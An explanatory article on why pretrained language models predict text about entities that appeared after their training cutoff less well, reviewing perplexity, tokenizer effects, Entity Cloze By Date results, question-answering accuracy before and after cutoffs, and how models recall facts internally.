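# Why pretrained language models struggle with entities that appeared after their training data was collected

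## What a language model can know about an entity, and how perplexity measures it

A language model is a program that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Developers train it on a very large body of text collected up to some date. The model is worse at predicting text about people, products, storms and events that appeared after that date than text about older or popular ones. Researchers have studied this gap since about 2021, mostly using a score called perplexity, and have offered several explanations.

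### Training on the next token

The pieces, called tokens, are whole words or parts of words. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example "so long and thanks for", where the next word is likely to be "all" and unlikely to be "wasn't".

In each training step, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens of a real text. The training program compares these with the token that actually follows and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that the model would give that token a slightly higher probability next time. Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, was trained this way on more than 15 trillion tokens.

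A language model learns facts during training because they help it predict text, and nobody enters them separately. For example, it can put a high probability on "Virginia Woolf" after "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" only if its weights somehow link the book to its author. Virginia Woolf is an *entity*, a particular named thing such as a person, company, product, place or event.

A model's knowledge of an entity should therefore depend on the text that mentions it, and two recent experiments support this. In one, *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) tested nanochat, a family of small models whose entire training text is public, on questions that people had typed into Google. A search of the training text showed which questions had answers in it. A version with 1.9 billion weights answered 19.6% of those questions correctly, and 0.8% of the rest. The models were right more than twice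 as often when the answer appeared in more than 50 documents as when it appeared in one to five. The comparison is observational, and a question whose answer is missing from 97 million web pages is probably obscure in other ways too. Even when the answer was in the text, the 1.9-billion version was wrong about four times in five, and versions with 561 million weights were wrong nearly every time.

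In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of otherwise identical models, one on ordinary text and one on text with entity names replaced by placeholders such as PERSON184. The models trained on placeholders recalled facts at close to chance level at every size. Part of this drop comes from the design, since the test questions also contained placeholders. But when a question came with a passage containing the answer, these models did slightly better than the ones trained with names, so a model can learn to read competently without knowing anything about particular entities.

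### Fixed weights and the cutoff

A language model's weights stop changing when training ends. Using the model means giving it a prompt and drawing tokens from its probabilities, which doesn't change the weights. *Entity Cloze By Date* (Onoe, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) described the usual practice of the time as training a model once and then using it for years. Developers now release new models more often, but the weights of each release are still fixed.

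A fixed model can still receive later information through the prompt, if a user pastes in an article or the product runs a web search. Researchers test what the weights alone contain with *closed-book questions*, which the model must answer without a document or a search. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) introduced the term in its tests of Google's T5 models. On questions with answers in the training text, one nanochat model scored 19.6% closed-book and 46.8% when Gu and colleagues added a 200-word extract containing the answer.

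The *stated cutoff* is the date that a developer gives as the end of a model's training text. It is less sharp than it looks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives 30 April 2026. Yet OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists web pages crawled until about May 2026 and puts the latest collection of any data at 6 August. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) page separates a training data cutoff from a "reliable knowledge cutoff", up to which the model's knowledge is at its fullest. For Fable 5.1 both fall in June 2026. For the older Claude Haiku 4.5 the reliable date is February 2025, whereas Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* puts the end of its training data in July 2025, five months later. (Researchers can also infer an *effective cutoff* from a model's behaviour, and it often falls earlier than the stated one.)

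A *post-cutoff entity* is one that came into existence after the developer had collected the training text. To date entities, Onoe and colleagues took the earliest relevant date, such as a product's announcement or a company's founding, from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They left people out because years can pass between a person's birth and the first time anyone writes about them. A singer who was born in 1995 and became famous last month is not a post-cutoff entity by this definition, though the training text may contain just as little about them.

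### Perplexity, with a worked example

A model's answer to a closed-book question is either right or wrong. Perplexity is a finer measure because it uses the probability the model assigned to the actual text.

It starts from the surprise of a single token. If the model gave the token probability $p$, the surprise is $-\ln p$. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*. A token that the model was certain of has a surprise of 0, and the surprise grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise over all $N$ tokens of a text:

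$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$ is the probability that the model gave to token $t_i$ after the tokens before it. Take a text of three tokens:

| Token | Probability | Surprise in nats |
|---|---|---|
| first | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| second | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| third | 0.02 | 3.91 |

The surprises add up to 6.91 nats and average 2.30, so the perplexity is $e^{2.30}$, which is 10. A model choosing among ten equally likely tokens at every step would have the same perplexity. Lower perplexity is better. The third token accounts for more than half of the total surprise.

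Perplexities multiply where surprises add, so the way to compare two of them is to take their ratio and then its logarithm:

$$\ln\frac{\text{perplexity}_A}{\text{perplexity}_B} = \text{average surprise}_A - \text{average surprise}_B$$

A difference of 0.1 nats per token multiplies perplexity by about 1.105. Onoe and colleagues test models on *masked spans*, a few words hidden from a sentence for the model to predict. When they replaced the name of a well-known entity with the words "the entity", T5's median perplexity on the hidden words rose by 32.2%. The logarithm of 1.322 is 0.28, so this is an increase of about 0.28 nats per token. The model gave the correct tokens roughly three quarters of the probability it had given them when the name was present.

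### Why raw perplexities do not compare

A model with a perplexity of 5.6 on a text has not necessarily predicted that text better than a model with a perplexity of 10.

One reason is that developers choose different tokenizers, the components that cut text into tokens. According to Anthropic, a million tokens hold about 555,000 words with its current tokenizer, compared with about 750,000 with the older one, so the same text now makes about a third more tokens. In the worked example, if another tokenizer cuts the text into four tokens instead of three and the model gives the whole text the same probability, the total surprise is still 6.91 nats. The average drops to 1.73 and the perplexity to 5.6, even though the model predicts the text no better.

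A common remedy is to divide the total surprise by a measure of text length that doesn't depend on the tokenizer. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) lists words and bytes as options, and "bits per byte" has become a standard score (a bit is the unit of surprise when logarithms are to base 2, about 0.69 nats). This helps, but less than its users tend to assume. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) scored untrained models, which give every token in their vocabulary the same probability. If the tokenizer didn't affect the score, these models would all score the same. But two tokenizers with vocabularies of 200,000 tokens, built by different methods, gave scores 0.88 bits per byte apart on the same English text. The model whose tokenizer splits the text into fewer tokens makes fewer guesses, so its total surprise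 is lower. Untrained models are an extreme case, but it is safer to compare models that share a tokenizer.

Models also differ in how much of the sentence they can use. T5 can use the words on both sides of a masked span, while GPT-Neo can use only those before it. On the same masked spans about popular entities, T5 had a perplexity of 13.0 and GPT-Neo, a larger model, had 28.6. Onoe and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures, partly because of this difference.

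Even for a single model, some texts are harder to predict than others for reasons unrelated to new entities. *Expect the Unexpected?* (Lin and Zeldes, 2026) gives the example that, out of context, the phrase "the tips of the noses of the aardvarks" has a lower average surprise than the single word "People", because it is full of easy words like "of" and "the". The mix of subjects also changes over time. Many of the entities that Onoe and colleagues dated to 2020 relate to COVID-19, and comparatively few are sports events. In their results, GPT-Neo has slightly higher perplexity on popular entities (28.6) than on lesser-known ones from 2017 to 2019 (27.8), which would be odd if raw perplexity measured only familiarity.

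A perplexity of 33 on sentences about new entities means very little by itself, so every study needs a comparison that holds something fixed. A study can compare one model's perplexity on the same sentence with and without a definition of the entity, or compare the perplexities of two models with different training cutoffs on the same text. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025), a test built from web crawls of 2013 to 2024, reports each score relative to that of a model of the same size trained on text up to July 2024. How much a study of post-cutoff entities can be trusted depends largely on how well it chose this comparison.

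### Predicting a name and predicting what follows it

Perplexity on a text about a new entity also combines the probability the model assigns to the entity's name with the probability it assigns to what the text says about the entity once named. For example, a model whose training text ends before the 2021 storm might be tested on the sentence "Hurricane Ida made landfall in Louisiana". The first quantity is the probability of "Ida" after "Hurricane", and the second is the probability of "Louisiana" after "Hurricane Ida made landfall in".

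Perplexity is an imperfect measure of what a model knows about an entity. Even a model trained on thousands of articles about Hurricane Ida cannot reliably predict the name "Ida" from the word "Hurricane", because the writer could mean another storm. A model with no knowledge of Ida can still give "Louisiana" a fair probability, because hurricanes often strike there. Some new names are also easy to predict from their parts, such as "Apple Card", a 2019 product whose name consists of two very common words.

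Language models can be much worse at predicting new words than other words. *Mind the Gap* (2021) identified 287 words that had newly come into use and measured a perplexity of 110 on them, compared with 22 on all words, a difference of 1.6 nats per token. Most of the difficulty was in predicting a word's first appearance in a document. The model predicted the second appearance much better because it could repeat the word from the preceding text.

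A name can help a model predict the words after it, provided that the model's weights associate something with that name. Lin and Zeldes put the name of an entity from a document, followed by a colon, before each of the document's sentences and measured the surprise of the sentences only. For a text about discrimination, the prompt was "Discrimination:" in one condition and "Psychologists:" in another. Names of entities central to the document lowered the surprise of its sentences by about a third of a standard deviation, while names of marginal ones hardly changed it.

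*A Neural Language Model for Dynamically Representing the Meanings of Unknown Words* (2017) reported one perplexity for entity words that reappear in a document and another for the words that follow entities. It found that updating the model's input representation of an entity as the document went on improved predictions of the words that followed it, while updating the output representation improved predictions of repeated mentions of the entity itself.

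Later studies often measure only one of the two. Onoe and colleagues mask only spans that come after the name and start within ten words of it, so their scores don't measure how well the model predicts the name itself. Li and colleagues compute a separate perplexity over proper nouns, which includes the names but leaves out most of the text about them. Overall perplexity includes both, but averages them with the rest of the text. If a 100-token paragraph contains a new three-token name, and the loss on each of those tokens is 3 nats higher than it would be for a familiar name, the average loss rises by only 0.09 nats and the perplexity by about 9%.

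### Three explanations for the gap

The simplest explanation for the gap on post-cutoff entities is that the model has read nothing about them, so its weights hold no facts that would help it predict text about them. A rival explanation is temporal drift, the change over time in the words, subjects and style of text, which would make newer text harder to predict even where it mentions nothing new. A third explanation concerns how models learn. They can use a new fact given in the prompt, but further training on that fact does not reliably store it in the weights in a form they can use later.

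## How much worse models do on entities that appeared after their cutoff

The most direct measurement comes from *Entity Cloze By Date* (2022), in which Onoe and colleagues tested three models on sentences about entities from before and after the end of their training text. Every model had its highest perplexity on the newest entities, 20% to 37% above its perplexity on entities from the three years before. Nobody seems to have repeated this test on the models of 2025 and 2026, so the recent evidence is mostly question-answering accuracy.

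### How Entity Cloze By Date works

Onoe and colleagues collected entities that Wikidata dates to 2017 or later and kept those whose English Wikipedia article had at least 500 words in September 2021. This gave them about 2,100 entities, including Hurricane Ida, the Apple Card and the TV series *Emily in Paris*. The set has 599 entities from 2017 but only 158 from 2021, because Wikidata's editors had not yet added many of the latest ones.

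They set aside the first paragraph of each article, took later sentences that mention the entity by name, and masked a few words at a time. Half of the masked spans are noun phrases, and the other half are random runs of one to five words. Each span must start within ten words of the name, which makes the spans depend more on the entity. Replacing the name with "the entity" raised T5's median perplexity by 32.2% with this rule and by 25.9% without it.

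The comparison group was 1,910 popular entities from any period, chosen by how many people had edited each entity's Wikipedia article and how many other articles linked to it.

One test sentence is about Grace, a hurricane of August 2021. It includes "after Grace exited the Dominican Republic, ___ were lifted", where the hidden words are "all tropical storm watches". T5 and BART can use the words on both sides of the blank, but GPT-Neo can use only those before it. A model with no information about the storm might mistake Grace for a person, and then "travel restrictions" would be a reasonable guess.

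Each model receives the sentence in four versions:

- the original sentence
- the sentence with "the entity" in place of "Grace"
- the original sentence, preceded by a one-sentence definition of some other entity, picked at random
- the original sentence, preceded by the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on Grace, which identifies it as a hurricane

The random definition tests whether extra text changes the score regardless of its content. In all four versions, the score is the perplexity of the masked words alone. Onoe and colleagues averaged within each entity first so that an entity with a hundred masked spans would not dominate the result.

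### Results for three models

The models are small by today's standards. T5 has 770 million weights, BART has 406 million and GPT-Neo has 1.3 billion. Onoe and colleagues treat entities from 2017 to 2019 as seen in training and those from 2020 and 2021 as unseen.

| Model and input | Popular | 2017–2019 | 2020–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, original | 13.02 | 15.39 | 19.43 |
| T5, name removed | 18.28 | 22.35 | 26.69 |
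| T5, random definition | 12.10 | 14.33 | 17.34 |
| T5, own definition | 11.04 | 11.73 | 13.60 |
| BART, original | 22.70 | 21.09 | 28.79 |
| BART, name removed | 33.33 | 30.56 | 39.25 |
| BART, random definition | 27.69 | 25.59 | 33.74 |
| BART, own definition | 21.10 | 17.66 | 22.00 |
| GPT-Neo, original | 28.61 | 27.81 | 33.36 |
| GPT-Neo, name removed | 54.01 | 51.46 | 54.81 |
| GPT-Neo, random definition | 39.46 | 41.03 | 45.92 |
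| GPT-Neo, own definition | 23.19 | 19.09 | 22.33 |

On the original sentences, T5's perplexity is 26% higher for entities from 2020–2021 than for entities from 2017–2019. The increase is 37% for BART and 20% for GPT-Neo. In nats per token, the differences are 0.23 for T5, 0.31 for BART and 0.18 for GPT-Neo. For BART, the probability of a correct token is typically about a quarter lower when the sentence is about a new entity.

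Only T5 has its lowest perplexity on the popular entities. BART and GPT-Neo did slightly worse on them than on entities from 2017 to 2019. These differences probably mean little, because they are small and the sentences in the two groups cover different subjects. Different subjects could also affect the main gap, but that gap is larger and has the same direction in all three models.

The scores on the original sentences by year show where the change occurs:

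| Model | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 15.28 | 14.78 | 16.43 | 19.81 | 18.60 |
| BART | 22.74 | 19.52 | 21.00 | 28.03 | 30.53 |
| GPT-Neo | 28.91 | 27.55 | 26.63 | 33.15 | 33.81 |

Perplexity jumps between 2019 and 2020 rather than climbing steadily each year. The jump comes roughly where the training text of T5 and BART ends, as one would expect if the gap depends on whether that text covers the entity. But 2020 was also the first year of the pandemic, and perplexity would jump at the same point if articles about that year were simply harder to predict.

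GPT-Neo could in principle help separate the two, because its training text included a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia and so covered a few of that year's entities. But its perplexity is almost as high for 2020 as for 2021. This is weak evidence either way, since most of 2020 came after that copy.

An entity's own definition lowered perplexity for every model and every group, and most of all for the new entities. For T5 on 2020–2021 it fell from 19.43 to 13.60. Part of T5's improvement has nothing to do with what the definition contains, since even a random definition brought it down to 17.34. BART and GPT-Neo did worse with a random definition than with none. (The rows with the name removed also allow a rough estimate of how much of the gap belongs to the entity and how much to the surrounding text.)

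### How firm the gap is

The gap of 20% to 37% is a rough estimate, even though the table reports decimals. Onoe and colleagues divided their entities into a test half and a development half, and the figures above come from the test half. For T5, they also counted how often the exact hidden words were among the model's ten best guesses. In the test half, this happened for about 27% of spans for 2017 to 2019 and 22% for 2020 and 2021. In the development half, the figures were nearly equal, at 25.6% and 25.2%.

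T5's perplexity in the development half is nearly flat too, staying between 5.8 and 6.2 on noun phrases in every year from 2017 to 2021. (These perplexities are much lower than those in the test half, probably because they were averaged differently, but that shouldn't hide a gap.) Each half contains only about 260 entities from 2020 and 2021, so whether T5 shows any gap seems to depend on which entities were chosen. There is no such breakdown for BART, which had the largest gap, or for GPT-Neo.

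The dataset also gives some entities questionable dates, such as 2020 for the iPhone SE and RNA vaccines. Apple sold an earlier iPhone SE in 2016, and researchers had written about RNA vaccines since the 1990s, so training text from 2019 would have contained both names. Errors like these make the measured gap too small.

The test sentences all come from Wikipedia, which introduces an opposite error. GPT-Neo's training text contained older versions of many of the same articles, so the model may have trained on some of the test sentences about pre-2020 entities word for word. It would then predict the hidden words well because it had memorised the sentences, regardless of what else it had learned about the entities. That would make the measured gap larger than a lack of knowledge about new entities can explain.

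### How surprising a new name is

*Entity Cloze By Date* measures only how well models predict the words after a name. The best figures for predicting the names themselves are still from *Mind the Gap*, which trained a model on news up to September 2017 and tested it on news from 2018 and 2019.

The 287 "emerging new words" in *Mind the Gap* each occur at least 50 times in the test articles, and either never occur in the training text or are at least five times rarer there. One is "Novichok", the nerve agent used in an attack in England in 2018. Another is "Ardern", the surname of the politician who became prime minister of New Zealand in late 2017. She had been in parliament for years by then, so she is not strictly a post-cutoff entity, but the training text contained little about her compared with what followed. New words in general are common. In a larger news collection that the paper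 also used, about 27% of the distinct words in each month had never occurred in the training text.

Perplexity was 110 on the 287 words, against 22 on all words, but it differed greatly between first and second mentions. The first time one of these words appeared in an article, its perplexity was 695, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 700. At the second mention, perplexity was 76 if the first was still within the text the model could use, and 2,719 in long articles where it no longer was. A low perplexity on a repeated name is therefore not evidence that a model knows anything about the entity.

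This last figure is higher than the one for first mentions, which is odd because the model had at least as much information to use. A likely reason is that such cases occur only in long articles, which may use a different mix of new words. Current models can process far longer texts at once, so ordinary news articles no longer cause this problem.

The comparison between 110 and 22 exaggerates the effect of newness. The 22 is an average over all words, including easy ones such as "of" and "the", and even familiar names are harder to predict than those. A fairer comparison would score the same 287 words with a model trained on text from 2018 and 2019. *Mind the Gap* trained such a control model, but the paper reports the breakdown by mention only for the outdated model.

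Drinkall, Rahimikia and colleagues (2024) came closer to that comparison in *Time Machine GPT*. They trained twelve models, one for each year from 2011 to 2022, on news and Wikipedia text from no later than that year. Each model has 117 million weights and trained on 2.5 billion tokens with the same proportions of news and Wikipedia, so they differ mainly in the date of their text. The perplexity of "COVID-19" is very high in the models from before the pandemic and very low in later ones. The curve for "coronavirus" has the same shape.

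Drinkall and colleagues also measured the perplexity of the names of 310 national leaders who took office between 2013 and 2020. Models trained on text up to 2022 predicted these names better than models limited to text from the time. This remained true after they trained the 2022 model on a billion more tokens of older text, which did not erase what it had learned about the leaders.

Each comparison uses the same name, so the difficulty of the words cannot explain these differences. But Drinkall and colleagues scored each name with no text before it, so their curves show how familiar a string of characters is to a model, not how well it would predict a sentence about the pandemic. The models are also very weak. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage, they score about 25%, the same as guessing, while the original GPT-2 of the same size scores 31%. This matters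 less for comparing one year with another, since all twelve models are about equally weak.

### Perplexity tests since 2022

*NEO-BENCH* (Zheng, Ritter and Xu, 2024), a test of new words, is the closest successor for newer models. Zheng, Ritter and Xu collected 2,505 English words and phrases that had come into use around 2020 to 2023, such as "doomscrolling" and "long covid", and filtered out the names of entities. For the perplexity test, they took 422 passages with a blank, filled each blank in turn with the new word, an existing word that also fits, and 5,000 common words, and ranked the resulting passages by perplexity. Among nine open models with six to seven billion weights, those with later cutoffs had lower perplexities on the new words.

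If a newer model does better on a new name, only part of the improvement may come from newer text, because later models are usually better in other ways too. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) measured how well 36 models with cutoffs from October 2023 to March 2026 recognise people's names. Recognition rose with later cutoffs for every group of people, including one that contained the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who was famous long before any of these cutoffs.

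Zheng and colleagues tested each translation system on pairs of sentences that differed by one word. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several commercial translators correctly translated 34% to 47% of 100 English sentences that contained a new word. When the new word was replaced with an existing word that fitted the sentence, the systems correctly translated 67% to 73%. Words that had emerged before 2020 also caused errors, often because they were old words with a new meaning.

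Other recent studies share part of the *Entity Cloze By Date* design. *AgREE* (2025) used Wikidata to find 332 entities from the first months of 2025, but its task was to complete facts about them in a database. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) ran an existing perplexity test on five more models, using successive versions of the same Wikipedia pages and no new entities. Li and colleagues measured perplexity on proper nouns, with old and new names combined.

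Repeating this would not be difficult, because researchers have trained other series of models with fixed end dates. One is ChronoGPT, which has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) names it as an example and adds models trained on Polish text from before 1918.

### Accuracy before and after the cutoff

Closed-book questions are a cruder measure than perplexity, but results exist for much newer models. The most detailed are in *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026). *LUMOS* tested OLMo 2, a family of models whose training text is public. It used another language model to write multiple-choice questions about entities in that text, and compared them with questions about events after 25 March 2025, which the text cannot cover. The later questions come from RealTime QA, a collection of news questions, and from Wikipedia articles on current events. Each question has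 four options, so guessing gives 25%.

To remove questions that a model could answer from older knowledge, Ye and colleagues also put the later questions without the options, eleven times to each of three models. They discarded every question that any model had answered correctly even once. They warn that this favours questions the models fail, and so they also report accuracy on the full set:

| Questions | 7 billion weights | 13 billion | 32 billion |
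|---|---|---|---|
| In training text, academic | 75.5% | 79.8% | 83.0% |
| In training text, web | 70.1% | 74.3% | 80.2% |
| Current events, all | 47.5% | 52.6% | 60.5% |
| Current events, failed only | 32.9% | 36.4% | 43.8% |
| RealTime QA, all | 24.6% | 32.0% | 41.8% |
| RealTime QA, failed only | 33.9% | 38.2% | 43.6% |

When all questions are included, the largest model scored 20 points lower on current events than on questions from web text in its training data. When only the failed questions are included, the difference is 36 points. *LUMOS* concludes that accuracy on unseen content stays below 50% even for the largest model, but that is true only after this filtering. On the full set of current events questions, the model's accuracy is above 60%.

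On RealTime QA, by contrast, accuracy rose after filtering, even though removing questions that models can answer should lower it. The two versions of that set probably differ in some other way, which makes their figures harder to trust.

Even the unfiltered gap mixes the effect of the cutoff with differences between the questions. For comparison, on questions about entities that occur exactly once in the training text, the three models scored 53.6%, 60.9% and 68.2%, only six to eight points above their scores on the full set of current events. If the questions are about equally hard, most of the gap comes from the difference between well-covered and barely mentioned entities, and accuracy drops only a little further when an entity is never mentioned.

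The wording of the questions can matter as much as their date. *Test of Time* (2025) made multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia's current events pages and spread them evenly before and after each model's cutoff. Accuracy fell after the cutoff by 2.7 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 1.0 for GPT-4 and 7.6 for GPT-4o mini. When a language model reworded the questions but kept the answer options, the drops shrank to 0.6 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 5.0 for GPT-4o mini, and GPT-4 scored 2.8 points higher on events after its cutoff than on earlier ones. Multiple-choice questions may be a poor way to detect missing knowledge, since a sensible guess is often enough.

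Accuracy can also fall because models decline to answer. *TiEBe* (2025) tested several models on notable events around the world. Accuracy was roughly stable for events from 2015 to 2022 but dropped markedly for 2023 to 2025, when the models' cutoffs fall. Most of the models also refused far more questions about those later years. Refusals count as failures here, but a model that refuses may still assign a reasonable probability to the right answer.

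Asking for a definition leaves less room for guessing. In *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) asked 21 models, including some with cutoffs in 2026, to define new Korean words. On average, the 13 commercial models correctly defined 34.7% of words from before their cutoffs and 11.1% of words from after. GPT-5.6 correctly defined 57.5% and 19.5%, and Gemini 3 Flash, the best model on both counts, 64.9% and 25.8%.

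These are words, not named entities, and a model can work out some of them from their parts. Some of the dates will also be slightly off, because Kim and colleagues relied on the earliest use they could find. Both problems would raise the scores on later words, so the models' actual recall of words from after their cutoffs is probably below 11.1%.

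## The first explanation: the model has read nothing about the entity

If a model recalls less about entities that its training text rarely mentions, a post-cutoff entity may be the extreme case. A model recalls the birthplaces of famous poets well and those of minor poets badly, and it has nothing to recall about a poet who first published after the cutoff. If so, the gap needs no explanation specific to new entities, and it should begin where the training text ends, roughly as Onoe and colleagues found. The evidence comes from research tracing how a model recalls a fact and research counting how often the training text states it.

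### How a model recalls a fact

A model represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward part then changes each token's numbers separately. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the feed-forward parts as the main place where facts enter these lists. Their weights expand the list, a filter removes the weak responses, and further weights shrink the result to the original length. Training can set these weights to link the features of one thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, to those of another, such as San Francisco.

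The usual account of recall goes back to *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). Suppose the prompt is "The basketball player Kawhi Leonard plays for the". Recall then takes three steps:

1. In the early layers, attention heads combine the tokens of the name at its last token.
2. Feed-forward parts add what the weights associate with this combination, such as his sport and his teams.
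3. In later layers, other attention heads copy the fact that fits the question to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next token.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found this route in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They copied internal numbers from a run with a well-known entity into a run with an unknown one, position by position, to see which ones restored the right answer. One attention head extracted two of Kawhi Leonard's teams, "Clippers" and "Raptors", from his name. It also extracted "Jamaican" and "Reggae" from the song title "Boombastic".

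Some parts of a model are largely specific to one entity. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) searched a 28-layer model for the single feed-forward number that responded most consistently to each entity's name. That number was in the first six layers for 99% of entities. Suppressing the number for Barack Obama sharply reduced the model's recall of facts about him but hardly affected its recall of facts about Donald Trump.

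Other models differ in the details. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) found that the second step runs along several parallel paths, so blocking one does not necessarily remove the fact. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that facts in Qwen models depend more on attention than on the feed-forward parts. But all of these models have to learn the link between a name and its facts during training.

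### When training has built no representation

For a post-cutoff entity, the early layers can still combine the tokens of the name. But training never linked that combination to anything, so the second step adds only information associated with the separate tokens, and the third step has little to copy.

Ferrando and colleagues found signs of this inside the models. They asked about players, films, cities and songs, and called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. They then found internal features that were active almost only on one group or the other. "Michael Jordan" activates the feature for known entities, and the misspelling "Michael Joordan" the one for unknown entities. They also tried 283 songs released after the models' cutoffs:

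| Model | "Known" feature active | "Unknown" feature active |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion weights | 6% | 53% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion weights | 22% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 13% | 76% |

These are among the few internal measurements on truly new entities. The "unknown" feature was inactive on a quarter to nearly half of the songs, perhaps because many song titles consist of ordinary words or repeat older titles. The test also didn't include obscure old songs for comparison, so it cannot show whether models process new names differently from rare ones.

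The features affect how much weight the model gives a name. The attention heads that extract facts put less weight on an unknown name than on a known one. When Ferrando and colleagues artificially strengthened the "unknown" feature, these heads put less weight on famous names too, although the effect was weak in the larger Gemma model. When a name gets less weight, the prediction relies more on the rest of the sentence.

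A simple classifier can also tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, tested the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion weights and were trained only on The Pile, a public collection of text. They used another language model to invent similar-sounding substitutes for the names of real people, companies and products. When they searched The Pile for a sample of these names, the median real name occurred between 112 and 1,989 times, depending on the type of fact, and the median invented name occurred at most twice. They then trained a linear classifier, which takes a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers at the last token of the name, to distinguish real names from invented ones. In models with more than two billion weights, it scored a randomly chosen real name above a randomly chosen invented one more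 than 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

However, the classifier may be detecting the style of the names rather than what the model has read. A language model invented all the unseen names, and such names may have a recognisable style even when they sound plausible. Real entities from after the cutoff would make a cleaner test. The comparison also leaves out names that appeared only occasionally in the training text, since the typical real name was common there.

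The Pythia models made little use of this internal signal. When they completed a sentence about where an invented person was born, they usually named a particular place instead of something vague but true, such as "his hometown". In the larger models, surprise was also lower for a wrong specific answer than for a correct vague one, while in the smaller models it was lower for the vague one. This is a serious fault in a model that answers questions. It matters less for perplexity, because real articles also name particular places, and a model that guesses among plausible places will sometimes give the right one a fair probability.

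### Accuracy and the number of documents

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known evidence that recall depends on how much a model has read. The researchers ran entity linking on 2.1 terabytes of training text. Entity linking matches each name in a text to an entry in a database, so that "Dante" and "Alighieri" count as the same poet. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

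A document that mentions both Dante and his birthplace doesn't necessarily say that he was born there. In a sample of 300 documents that mentioned both a question's entity and its answer, a third contained enough to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant to it. Still, counting these documents predicted accuracy better than counting every document that mentioned the question's entity. Among facts with fewer than five documents mentioning both, the count for the question's entity alone no longer correlated with accuracy.

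Accuracy rose steeply with the number of documents. BLOOM, a public model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were around ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were 10,000.

Rare facts might also be harder for some other reason, and Kandpal and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they found that people who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, so the rare questions were not harder to understand. Second, they trained a model with 4.8 billion weights twice, the second time without any of the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on the questions that originally had many relevant documents, which is good evidence that the documents matter. The second training run is close to an artificial cutoff, except that other documents about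 Dante, for instance, stayed in the training text if they didn't mention Florence.

Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to answer rare questions well. They plotted BLOOM's accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 documents against the logarithm of model size and extended the line. To match people, or a strong question-answering system of the time, a model would need more than $10^{18}$ weights. That is millions of times the size of the largest BLOOM model, so the exact number means little. The estimate also varied widely between datasets, and the paper's introduction gives $10^{15}$ as an example. Still, the results suggested that learning rare facts by making models larger would take a very large amount of compute.

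*Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu et al., 2023) found a similar decline in a stronger model. GPT-4 correctly answered 40.3% of questions about the most popular entities, 33.4% about those in the middle and 19.0% about the least popular. Sun and colleagues removed most entities that were too recent, so the cutoff explains little of this decline.

### Recall and rarity in 2026

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined model size and rarity in one formula. They asked models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked every reference against databases. The quality score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on whether a reference is real, correctly cited and relevant. For 16 models with 1 to 405 billion weights, the best fit was

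$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48\log_{10}P + 0.46\log_{10}S - 5.19)$$

Here $P$ is the number of weights in billions, $S$ is the number of published works on the topic, and $\sigma$ is a function that converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. For a model with 405 billion weights, the formula gives 0.81 for climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, and 0.35 for preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32.

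The formula explains about 60% of the variation in the scores, even though $S$ only approximates how much a model has read about a topic. The papers that models cited correctly show the same dependence. The papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for Llama 3.1 405B, so the larger model recalled papers that were less famous.

Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion weights to score 0.90 on the dropout topic. (The rounded coefficients above give about 33 trillion.) Their estimate is far below the one from BLOOM, but the tasks and targets differ too much to compare the two.

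A result can depend on frequency without reflecting recall. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) found that larger countries tend to get more mentions in the training text of the OLMo 2 model with 13 billion weights. A model could therefore often pick the larger of two countries by choosing the one it has seen more often, without having learned either area.

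### From one document to none

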